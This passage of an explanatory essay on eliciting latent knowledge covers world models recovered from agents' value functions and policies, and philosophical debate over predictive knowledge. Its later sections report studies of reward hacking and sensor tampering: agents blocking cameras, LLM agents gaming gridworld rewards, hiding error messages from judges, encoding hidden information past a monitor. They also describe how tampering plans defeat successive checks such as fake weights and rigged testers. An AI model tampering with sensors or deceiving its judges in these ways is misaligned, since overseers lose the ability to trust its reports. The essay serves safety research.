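The impossibility proof depends on an exact tie. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the exits in the right room pay 1.1 and 2.1 instead of 1 and 2. Arriving in the left room is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and arriving in the right room is worth 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89. No other state has either value, so an action worth 1.8 must lead to the left room. We can also tell which choice is best for the agent, and therefore which future to expect.

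Yau and colleagues also ask what can be inferred from the value of a single state, whereas P-learning takes as input the policy and the value of every action in every state. The policy shows which way the agent will turn even if both ways are equally good. But with the original rewards and only one goal, even the full table of action values would not show which room is on the left. Determining that would require a second goal whose rewards differ between the two rooms.

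Exact ties have zero probability if the rewards are random, but designers often use rewards of 0 and 1, which produce many ties. Letcher and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the rewards at the start of training. This removes exact ties but can leave near ties, which matter because real critics are imprecise. In the modified example, a critic that output 1.85 instead of 1.8 for going left, an error of less than 3%, would point to the wrong room.

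### Tests on grids, a robot arm and a car

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms with 68 open cells. They trained agents on some goals, extracted a world model from the agents' value functions, and used the model to plan for two goals the agents had not been trained on.

| Version | Effect of a move | Training goals | Return on the new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
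| Deterministic | The agent moves in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | The agent moves as chosen half the time and veers to one side or the other half the time | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four special cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers made the task easier in two of the versions. In the deterministic version, they added noise to the rewards to prevent ties. In the windy version, they specified that a move could only leave the agent in place or take it to one of the four neighbouring cells. That left five unknown probabilities per action, for which the theory requires four goals. The teleporting version needed far fewer than the 68 goals that would guarantee a correct model. But a plan can succeed even if the model is wrong about cells the agent rarely visits, so a near-optimal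 return does not show that every probability was correct.

Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to move its fingertip to four positions, then extracted a model of how its joint angles and speeds change. The critic's values were only roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, yet the model's error was 0.00012. Planning inside the model gave nearly optimal policies for reaching a more distant position, a given pair of joint angles, or a given pair of joint speeds, even though none of the training goals involved speed.

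Part of the low error may come from the model's form. It predicts a change to the current state and starts with that change close to zero, which is already a good guess if the arm moves little in one step. The planning results are harder to explain this way, because planning would fail in a model where nothing moved.

Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They trained one agent on four goals about position and the other on four goals about velocity. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. The result also shows that the two models share most of their errors, which probably come from the training or extraction method rather than the goals.

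They suggested from these results that an agent trained on a few narrow goals may encode a model of every variable those goals depend on. An arm's future position depends on its speed, so the values for position goals contain information about speed. By the same reasoning, the values should contain no information about a variable that does not affect any of the goals.

Better agents also had more accurate models. Across 42 network sizes on the Reacher task, with ten training runs for each, the rank correlation between an agent's return and its model's accuracy was 0.98, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. But this result comes from one task, and a larger network could improve both return and accuracy without either causing the other.

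An extracted model also might not exist inside the agent. With enough goals, almost any table of action values has exactly one best-fitting model, even if the values are nonsense. We know these agents' values contain information about the world because the extracted models match the real dynamics, but that match does not show that any part of the network represents the transitions or uses them to choose actions.

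### Editing what the critic sees

We can also find out what a critic has learned by changing one fact in its input and seeing how its output changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, gains 0.1 for each unit of health it recovers, and loses 0.1 for each unit it loses.

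Naderi and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, recorded 10,000 episodes and selected moments just before an achievement. They edited the agent's observation at each moment and kept everything else fixed. For the diamond, they made four versions by independently including or removing the diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. If the critic's output reflects the need for the pickaxe, the version with both should have the highest value. Someone who expected only that diamonds are valuable would predict that adding the diamond raises the value even without the pickaxe.

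| Expected result | Moments tested | Share with the expected result | Share if the order were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe has the highest of four values | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron ore with a stone pickaxe has the highest of four values | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |

The critic also usually gave nearby water or food the largest boost in value when the agent was in poor health and short of that resource.

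These results are good evidence that the critic's output depends on combinations of facts that matter for reward. Naderi and colleagues describe this as an implicit world model, but the critic may simply have learned that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together usually precede a reward, without representing what mining does to the map. Unlike P-learning, the experiment does not recover any transition probabilities.

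All the results also come from a single training run. To remove a diamond, the researchers replaced it with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the replacement was not neutral. They tested only moments just before the agent collected the diamond, so the test does not show whether the critic can detect that a distant diamond is reachable.

A failed test would also be hard to interpret. The critic has no memory, and it seems to use the items the agent is carrying to estimate how many achievements remain. Giving the agent the items from late in an episode lowered the value in both early and late scenes in 89% of episodes. This effect can hide a rule, such as that mining stone requires a wood pickaxe. The critic usually gave a lower value to a scene with stone when the agent had the pickaxe, presumably because the pickaxe is also a sign of progress.

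The critic's ordinary output helped explain one strange behaviour. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. Walking into lava did not reduce its reward, whereas slowly losing health did. In 72% of cases, the critic's output was negative just before the agent entered the lava, meaning that it predicted a net loss of reward from then on. When the researchers trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared.

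Editing observations lets people test guesses about what affects the critic's forecast, but only for facts that appear in the observation. In the small vault, people can edit the camera image to remove the picture of the diamond, but no edit corresponds to removing the real diamond from behind the picture.

### World models in a policy's choices

A policy can also reveal a world model, without access to a critic. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue many goals on request, including goals with several steps. They have the agent choose between two outcomes and infer from its choice which is more likely.

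Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then have the door open at most k times in ten presses, or it can step right and then have the door open more than k times. A competent agent's first step shows which outcome is more likely. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so the agent steps right when k is 6. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it steps left when k is 7. Because the agent's choice switches at k = 7, we estimate the probability as 7/10.

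The estimate improves as the agent becomes more capable. If it achieves every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a transition probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

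An experiment tested a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Richens and colleagues connect this to eliciting latent knowledge because extracting an agent's model could help supervisors check its plans when it understands the environment better than they do. The method needs no labels and no access to the network's activations. But the proof shows only that the policy's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan. It also requires an agent that accepts a wide range of goals, unlike the vault's agent. Actors and critics can specialise in different information, so a model recovered from an agent's policy may differ from one recovered from its critic.

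### What counts as a state

Both methods for recovering transition probabilities require a list of states as input. P-learning also requires the reward functions, and Letcher and colleagues do not extend it to agents that see only part of their environment. If the states are camera images, the result is a model of how those images follow one another.

In the small vault, that model would be correct but, like the successor representation, would not contain the diamond's location. Arriving in the state "camera shows the diamond" is worth 10 and arriving in "camera shows an empty vault" is worth 0. Guard's value of 9 therefore means that it leads to the first state with probability 0.9, and Screen's value of 10 means that it leads there with probability 1.

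The same issue arises for policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents with limited observations. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the theorem still defines goals by the true states. An agent that does well at these goals must make choices that reflect the true probabilities, even if it cannot tell when it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

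Adding the diamond's location to the list of states does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the vault has three possible states:

| State | Worth for the camera reward | Worth for the weight on the pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows the diamond, and the diamond is there | 10 | 10 |
| Camera shows the diamond, but the diamond is gone | 10 | 0 |
| Camera shows an empty vault, and the diamond is gone | 0 | 0 |

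The camera reward gives Screen a value of 10, which rules out the third state but fits any split of probability between the first two. If P-learning started with equal probabilities and allowed only valid ones, it would return a 50% chance that the diamond is still there, a figure that would come entirely from the initial guess.

A forecast of the weight on the pedestal would break the tie. The forecast for Screen is 0, so the probability that the diamond is still there must also be 0. But if the thief left an object of equal weight behind, the forecast would be 10, and the recovered model would assign probability 1 to the diamond being in the vault.

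## Whether a fact about the world can be stated as a forecast of experience

P-learning can recover the diamond's location only if someone has already included that location in the list of states. One way to avoid this requirement would be to define "the diamond is in the vault" by what the agent would experience if it went and checked. A general value function could then state the fact using only the agent's own actions and sensor readings.

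### The predictive knowledge hypothesis

*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) argues for the predictive knowledge hypothesis, which holds that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own stream of sensations and actions. On this view, "My keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel them.

Forecasts of experience are about what could happen, so a person can know where their keys are without ever reaching for them. These forecasts also depend on how the person behaves, and general value functions suit them because they predict what would follow from a given way of behaving.

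Part of Ring's motivation comes from Cyc, a very large database of facts that people entered by hand. Its makers asked website visitors to confirm, for example, that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. People can answer without having weighed either, by imagining lifting them. In Ring's view, Cyc lacked experience of the world, and more entries would not have supplied it.

### From a touch sensor to a floor plan

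Ring imagines a harder case than keys in a pocket, in which a robot has to learn about rooms and doorways from almost nothing. Its finger has a touch sensor, and its camera delivers pixels in scrambled order. At each step it can roll forward or back, turn 30° left or right, or extend the finger. Every forecast is ultimately about the touch sensor, and the camera only helps make the forecasts accurate.

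| Layer | What the robot works out | Everyday description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether it will touch something if it extends its finger | Something is in front of me |
| 2 | What the layer 1 forecast would be after one turn | Something is to my left or right |
| 3 | The same for all 12 directions | A map of what is within reach |
| 4 | Whether it can turn on the spot until it can touch something | I am next to something |
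| 5 | How many steps forward until the layer 4 forecast is high | The distance to an obstacle |
| 6 | The same for all 12 directions | A map of the obstacles |
| 7 | How long it can keep rolling with something close beside it | There is a wall beside me |
| 8 | How many steps until a layer 7 forecast is high | The distance to a wall |
| 9 | How many steps forward to a wall in each of 12 directions | A map of the walls |
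| 10 | How the distances in layer 9 compare | A small room, a large room or a hallway |
| 11 | Whether there is something close on both sides and a room just ahead | A doorway |
| 12 | Which rooms it can reach from which others | A floor plan |

The robot can be wrong about any of this. In one of Ring's examples, an obstacle disappears while the robot is facing away, and its map keeps showing the obstacle until the robot turns and looks.

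Ring did not build the robot. The thought experiment assumes unlimited experience and a learner that finds any pattern in its inputs, and Ring chose all 47 forecasts by hand. The experiment makes a good case that forecasts can express facts about rooms, but not that an agent would find the right forecasts or learn them. Ring leaves open whether there are limits to what forecasts can express. Walls are also an easier case than diamonds, because a wall matters to a rolling robot as something that blocks the way and can be touched, while a diamond matters to its owner for reasons that a touch sensor does not register.

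### The diamond as a conditional forecast

Applied to the vault, Ring's hypothesis gives the following argument:

1. The agent can check whether the diamond is in the vault, for example by picking up whatever is on the pedestal and putting it in a gem tester.
2. "The diamond is in the vault" means that checks of this kind would probably succeed.
3. A general value function can forecast their success. Its policy is to carry out the check, and its terminal value is 1 if the tester registers a diamond and 0 otherwise.
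4. With enough experience, the agent's estimate will be close to the correct value.
5. The agent therefore has an estimate of the probability that the diamond is in the vault, and the owner can read it.

Such a forecast would be useful even to someone who rejects the claim about meaning in step 2. Like the forecast of the weight on the pedestal, it could distinguish Guard from Screen.

But the conclusion depends on step 2. Without it, the agent has only estimated what a gem tester would show. The owner would still have to judge how reliably the tester indicates where the diamond is.

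### Lewis and Chisholm

The idea in step 2 has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* defines phenomenalism as the view that physical objects are reducible to the experiences people have or could obtain. One argument for it is that all our concepts come from experience and so can only be about experience. Ring similarly stresses that people learned everything they understand by interacting with the world. A note in the encyclopedia rejects the argument because its premise about where concepts come from is far less obvious than the claim that we have ideas about things outside experience.

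George Berkeley held in 1710 that physical objects are collections of ideas in the mind. This seems to imply that objects stop existing when nobody perceives them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* explains that Berkeley avoided this by having God perceive them when nobody else does. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis used a less drastic solution, conditionals. A conditional such as "If I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach out and grasp it, I would probably seem to feel something hard and round" can be true even when the room is empty.

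According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, these conditionals all have the form "given S, if A, then in all probability E", where S is how things appear, A is an action and E is the experience that follows. The word "seem" restricts each part to experience, so the analysis does not presuppose the physical objects it is meant to explain. A statement about a physical object is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of such conditionals.

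Ring cites William James as a forerunner and does not cite Lewis, but Ring's analysis closely matches Lewis's. Lewis's S corresponds to the agent's state, A to the policy and E to the predicted outcome. An objection to Lewis may therefore apply to Ring too.

Lewis did not accept that physical objects are made of experiences, though his analysis seems to imply it. As the encyclopedia article *Lewis, Clarence Irving (1883–1964)* explains, if a statement's whole meaning lies in conditionals about appearances, the statement seems to be about nothing but appearances. Lewis held that the conditionals express real connections, which exist whether or not anyone tests them.

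Roderick Chisholm attacked the analysis in his 1948 paper *The Problem of Empiricism*. His argument uses the rule of logic that whatever follows from a statement still follows after we add a second statement consistent with it. If Rex is a dog, then Rex is an animal, and learning that Rex is asleep cannot change that.

Suppose there is a doorknob in front of me, but an anaesthetic has left my fingertips permanently numb. If I reached out, I would probably not feel anything hard and round. The presence of the doorknob therefore does not imply that I would feel it if I reached out. That follows only if we also assume that my fingers work normally, which is another statement about a physical thing. Replacing that statement with conditionals about experience would require further assumptions of the same kind.

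The same is true of the gem tester. If it is broken, the check will fail even with the diamond in place. Suppose the tester never registers a diamond that isn't there, and the correct forecast is a 0.5 probability that the check will pass. This could be because the diamond is certain to be there but the tester works only half the time, or because the tester is perfect but the diamond has a 0.5 probability of being there. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the answer to the owner's question is different.

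### Lewis's reply

Lewis replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Chisholm's rule does not apply to statements of probability. An airline passenger will probably land safely, but probably won't if all the engines have failed, and these two statements do not conflict. Similarly, a person who reaches for a doorknob will probably feel it, but probably won't if their fingers are numb. Lewis had also allowed S to include how the circumstances of perception appear, so if my fingertips tingled, that would be part of S and a different conditional would apply.

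According to the encyclopedia, this reply only partly succeeds. Lewis was right that the two probabilities are compatible, but he had made the stronger claim that the presence of a doorknob is enough by itself to imply the conditional. If the numbness is recent and unnoticed, the reply works, because past experience still makes it probable that I will feel the doorknob. If my fingertips had always been numb without seeming so, past experience would never have supported the conditional, although the doorknob would be just as real. Firth suggested in 1950 that such cases are irrelevant, because the expectation of feeling something hard and round is part of what we mean by a doorknob. The encyclopedia concludes that Chisholm's challenge seems to remain.

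Lewis's reply has a precise counterpart for general value functions. A forecast is an average over all the situations that look the same to the agent. If gem testers break one time in a hundred, and nobody can see that they are broken, the correct forecast for a diamond that is certainly there is 0.99. The assumption that conditions are normal is still present, but it is now in the data, as the share of past checks in which the tester worked. The forecast remains a good guide to the diamond only while that share stays about the same, and a thief who breaks testers would change the share.

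Chisholm responded to the problem by proposing that when people spontaneously take themselves to be seeing a doorknob, their belief is justified unless something counts against it, and needs no support from past experience. The philosopher W. V. Quine concluded instead that statements about physical things have consequences for experience only in groups. Lewis rejected Quine's view because he thought it would leave beliefs supported only by one another and lead to scepticism.

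Quine's view fits Ring's robot quite well, since the robot's forecasts already depend on one another. An agent in the vault could forecast what the gem tester would show, and what would happen if it tried the tester on other stones. Together, many such forecasts might settle where the diamond is, even if none does alone. But then no single output means "the diamond is in the vault", so someone has to work out what the whole collection implies.

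### A fake, a lost past and an untestable scale

Chisholm argues against translating a physical statement into conditionals about experience. A defender of Ring could retreat to the weaker claim that if two possible worlds differ at all, some possible experience would reveal the difference.

Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a copy that matches it atom for atom. Every check on the stone gives the same result as before, so all forecasts about the pedestal are unchanged. A defender of the weaker claim can point to other forecasts, because anyone who followed the thief home would find a second diamond. This answer works as long as the original, or some trace of it, exists. Chisholm's side can say that a different stone is on the pedestal, but has no better way of finding this out. By Chisholm's own account of perception, an owner who looks at the copy and takes it for the original has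 a justified but false belief.

A past event can be even harder to state as a forecast. Suppose a thief took the diamond at midnight, put it back at one o'clock and left no trace in the vault or in anyone's memory. From then on, every forecast is the same as if nothing had happened. We can still describe the theft by saying that at half past midnight, the correct forecast for finding the diamond on the pedestal was 0. Ring defines the correct value by the environment's actual state, so this number exists even if no agent could learn it. But Ring also requires that an agent can verify its knowledge by interacting with the world, which is impossible here. And the environment's state at half past midnight is not an experience, so this solution relies on the kind of fact that the hypothesis was supposed to reduce to predictions.

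Lewis took a stricter view of the past. He held that part of the meaning of "empirical reality" is that the past can be known, and that sceptical alternatives are meaningless if no experience could bear on them. This makes it difficult to say that the midnight theft happened at all, which is hard to accept because the diamond either left the vault or didn't.

The problem can arise even for a fact about the present, such as whether the pedestal's scale is accurate. Suppose nobody can open the pedestal or put a known weight on the scale. The agent can learn to forecast the scale's readings very well, but not whether the scale is accurate. In Ring's terms, "the scale is accurate" would mean that the scale would give the right reading if a known weight were put on it. Ring's definition gives each policy a set of states in which it can start. The policy for this test has no such states, so the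 forecast has no value in any state and no data could train it.

Lewis's version does better here, because a conditional about testing the scale can be true even if nobody tests it. However, the conditional is presumably true because of how the scale is built, which is another physical fact. Chisholm's objection explains why the reading alone implies nothing about the diamond, but it does not help the owner decide whether to trust the scale.

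### Differences that matter, and to whom

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a difference no possible experience could reveal may not matter to an agent. Ring attributes to James the similar view that a useful distinction must have practical consequences: to tell two things apart, one must be able to treat them alike and observe different results. If two vaults would respond identically to everything anyone could ever do, no choice could turn out observably better in one than in the other, so an agent loses nothing in practice by treating them as the same. This is a good answer to the midnight theft, and to the perfect copy if the thief has destroyed the original without trace.

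This answer is less convincing about what people value. A parent can care whether their children will be safe after the parent dies, and a museum can care whether its diamond is the original. More importantly for eliciting latent knowledge, the answer covers only differences that nobody could discover, whereas most thefts are hidden only from certain sensors for a certain time. An owner deceived by a picture in front of the camera could discover the theft by walking into the vault, or would find out a year later when trying to sell the diamond.

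So it matters whose possible experience counts. Under Ring's hypothesis, knowledge is private, and the robot's forecasts are in what we might call first-person language. Its number of steps to the wall depends on its wheels and the carpet, so a different robot in the same place would have a different number. Ring warns against reading such a forecast as an objective distance. "The diamond is in the vault" is in third-person language, like "west" and unlike "left", which depends on the way the speaker is facing. The owner, the agent and an insurer can all use it, even though they have different sensors and ways of checking.

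To learn what the agent knows, the owner needs to translate the agent's first-person forecasts into this shared language. In an early account by Lewis, two people can share a concept even if their sensory tests for it differ, as long as their definitions have the same structure and their behaviour fits together. An agent that recognises diamonds by weight could then mean the same by "diamond" as an owner who recognises them by sight. Quine later objected that several translations can fit everything a speaker says and does, and everything the speaker would be disposed to say and do. The direct translator and the human simulator agree over a much narrower range, the cases that people can check, but the owner could catch a wrong translation only in those cases.

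## Why value forecasts cannot flag sensor tampering

An owner who reads the critic's output before each plan might hope to use it as a burglar alarm and stop any plan whose value looks wrong. For tampering that works, this alarm fails:

1. A critic learns to forecast the discounted total of recorded reward.
2. Recorded reward depends only on the sensor record, or on a judge who sees only that record.
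3. The critic's forecasts are accurate.
4. If two plans produce the same sensor records with the same probabilities, the critic therefore gives them the same value.
5. An alarm that depends only on the value goes off for both plans or for neither.

Guard and the version of Screen whose picture may fall down are two such plans, which even a distributional critic cannot tell apart.

An accurate critic gives the ordinary Screen a value of 10 and Guard a value of 9, because successful tampering raises recorded reward. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose Screen. The owner could instead set the alarm to go off at suspiciously high values, but it would also go off for a better lock that never failed, since that would have a value of 10 too.

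A human judge has the same problem as the camera. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse training from human feedback when the policy can see everything and the judge sees only some observations, o. The judge has a belief B about which history of the world, s, lies behind them, and scores them by the return expected under that belief:

G_obs = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Let G(s) be the true return of history s, and G_obs(s) the return the judge infers from the observations. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each history always produces the same observations, training on unlimited feedback favours the policy with the highest average G_obs rather than the highest average G. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the judge takes a log without error messages as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide the messages.

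Suppose a wary judge watches the vault's camera and believes that a diamond on the screen is real with probability 0.95. Each step with a diamond on the screen scores 0.95, so Guard is worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 and Screen is worth 9.5. The judge's doubt lowers both values by 5% and leaves their order unchanged. Lang and colleagues note one exception, which they call unrealistic, where a judge who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly could score it correctly without observing anything.

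### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave an early form of the argument. It describes a hypothetical device, the delusion box, that all of an agent's observations pass through. With each action, the agent sends the box a program that determines what comes out. If the reward arrives as part of the observations, the agent can make the box output the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

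The agent first has to find out that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability p, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), because no step can pay more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work pays 0.5 per step, this happens once p passes about 0.67. If it pays 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91.

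Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for predicting its own observations would also use the box, because it could then make those observations trivially easy to predict. So rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts would not stop it from tampering with its sensors. But an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because the box hides the more complex world. These arguments are about idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and they are not presented as rigorous proofs.

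### Fake diamonds and a blocked camera

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with that program's input. Its example of input tampering closely resembles Screen. An agent on a grid gets a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It sees four squares at a time, and by visiting a special square it can tape a small picture of a diamond over part of its camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with pictures and then walking to the goal area.

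Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what can affect what. Tampering can help the agent only if a path runs from its actions, through the thing it tampers with, to its reward. The camera lies on such a path. The agent also has a reason not to tamper with the camera, since it needs it to see where it is going. Under Screen this reason disappears, because the agent has nothing left to do once the picture is in place.

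*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an agent learned to block a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues after another box goes in, and the agent can score a second time. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 30. Without discounting, their values are 0.90 and 1.70.

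The agent's values came from value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, so a badly trained critic can't explain why the agent blocked the camera when it planned far enough ahead. A neural network trained with PPO also learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined published data in which this network cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%.

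Language-model agents show a similar gap between recorded reward and what the designers wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test worlds with a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures the intended behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted these worlds to text. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make all of them look watered.

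| Model | Reward the agent received | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

A perfect forecast of total reward would rank these four policies in the reverse order of their hidden scores, although three of those scores are close together. The prompts did not describe the task, so the results do not show that any model meant to cheat.

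Çağatan and Zhao also used GRPO to train smaller models on a boat race that rewards crossing arrow tiles. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one tile. Their reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score stayed near 0. There was no such gap before training.

### What a surprised critic reveals

Real critics have prediction errors, and these can reveal a new kind of tampering. Suppose a critic trained on Guard assigns Screen a value of 0, perhaps because the camera has always shown an empty vault after a thief approached. The first run of Screen returns 10, and an error that large would be easy to notice.

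The surprise shrinks as the critic learns. If each run moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the return, the next surprises are 9 and 8.1, and after 22 runs they are below 1. A surprise of 1 is routine in this vault, because every successful run of Guard returns 10 against a forecast of 9. If the critic had generalised from Guard and valued Screen at 9 from the start, even the first run of Screen would have looked routine.

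The surprise also comes too late to save the first diamond, and a new honest plan can cause a surprise just as easily. Early in training, logging surprises could still help people choose which runs to examine.

### Penalties for thefts that come to light

People sometimes discover a theft later, and the reward can then include a penalty. Suppose the owner opens the vault once and the agent loses 20 if the diamond is gone, while the camera reward continues as before.

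| When the owner opens the vault | Value of Guard | Value of Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 10 |
| 10 steps after the start | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 40 steps after the start | 9.0 | 9.7 |

If an inspection comes early, the critic assigns Guard a higher value than Screen. If it comes 40 steps away, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 0.3, and Screen again has the higher value. A larger penalty or a γ closer to 1 would increase the effect of later inspections on these values.

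The critic forecasts only whether the theft will be discovered, however large the penalty. If the thief leaves a copy that fools the owner, Screen has a value of 10 even with an early inspection. If the owner is likely to mistake the real diamond for a fake, Guard's value falls even though the diamond is safe. The inspection only lengthens the record, and two plans that produce the same longer record still have the same value.

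### Changing what the reward depends on

As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues consider making the reward depend on the agent's full history of actions and observations. If the reward program's input includes the command to hang the picture, the program can withhold reward for what the camera shows afterwards. They show that a suitable reward of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy does the task reliably, because the program can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. But anyone who could write this program could use the policy directly. The practical difficulty is recognising tampering among actions that people do not understand.

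Another remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Hibbard. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents it as the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward. The remedy requires an accurate model of the world, but the paper argues that an agent without one has more basic problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

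A critic trained on such a reward would forecast how long the agent will believe the diamond is there, which is much closer to what the owner wants to know. But the reward program must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, and doing that is already most of the ELK problem.

Their analysis also shows that a model trained to predict observations learns to track the diamond only if some possible future observation depends on where the diamond is. In their grid, trying to add a fifth picture clears the lens, so the real diamonds may come back into view. In a vault where the picture never comes down and nobody looks behind it, nothing would train the model to represent the theft.

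Farquhar and colleagues instead use a value function to help prevent tampering. Their method, MONA, trains the agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an approval score for the current action. In the camera experiment, the approval comes from the value function of a trusted policy that pushes in one box as intended. That value includes only the reward the trusted policy would get, so the agent gets no credit for a plan to score twice. In the published data for the PPO version, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

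This works because a value function is defined for a particular policy. One could also compare the trusted policy's critic with the agent's own. At the start of the earlier example, the trusted policy's critic would output 0.90 and the agent's would output 1.70. The gap would show that the agent has found a way to get more reward, but not whether it did so by tampering or by a cleverer honest plan.

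MONA requires a source of approval that does not depend on outcomes. In another MONA experiment, a language model rewrites loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and each application is then accepted or rejected. When approval was based on the results of decisions made by a frozen copy of the model, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary.

Heath replaced the trusted value function with classifiers learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have been too poorly trained to discover how to cheat.

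### Forecasts of other sensors and of inspections

General value functions can add forecasts that do not depend on the camera. The table compares the camera and scale with a forecast of whether the stone on the pedestal would pass a gem tester in a new inspection.

| Plan | Camera total | Weight total | Probability of passing the inspection | Probability that the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
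| Guard | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Screen | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen, with an equal weight on the pedestal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen, with an equal weight and a rigged tester | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Each new forecast catches a tampering plan that the earlier forecasts missed, until another plan gets past the new one too. Chisholm's objection implies that a passed inspection is evidence of a diamond only if the tester is working normally.

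These forecasts can still help, because an extra check may be difficult to fool and an agent that gets no reward for fooling it has no reason to try. That protection weakens once the owner acts on the forecasts. If the owner rejects every plan whose forecast weight is low, a search for the highest camera reward among the remaining plans will favour Screen with an equal weight. The veto then encourages faking the weight just as much as rewarding the weight would.

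One proposal for ELK is to leave some sensors out of what the predictor is asked to forecast, but have people check those sensors' readings before labeling the training examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that the human simulator can learn to predict the extra readings too, then report what a human would conclude from the full set. This may take little extra computation. The AI might notice the sensors, or guess their locations based on where people have put sensors before.

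Another proposal is to predict the readings of sensors that nobody has installed. An ordinary general value function cannot learn to do this, because it needs recorded readings of its cumulant. The proposal is therefore to place real sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then give the model descriptions of imaginary sensors.

The Alignment Research Center sees two ways that asking a model to predict the readings of imaginary sensors could fail. First, all the sensors in the training data existed, so a model that can tell a sensor does not exist may instead predict what happens when someone enters a false description. Second, if the AI finds and tampers with every sensor it can, it would have tampered with the imaginary sensor too, so the correct forecast is the tampered reading.

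People could also wait until the vault looks safe and then ask another AI to design an experiment, such as an X-ray of the room, that would show it isn't. But the AI that ran the vault may have tampered with the instruments or with whatever carries out the experiment. The experiment could also involve tampering that produces convincing signs of trouble in a vault where nothing is wrong.

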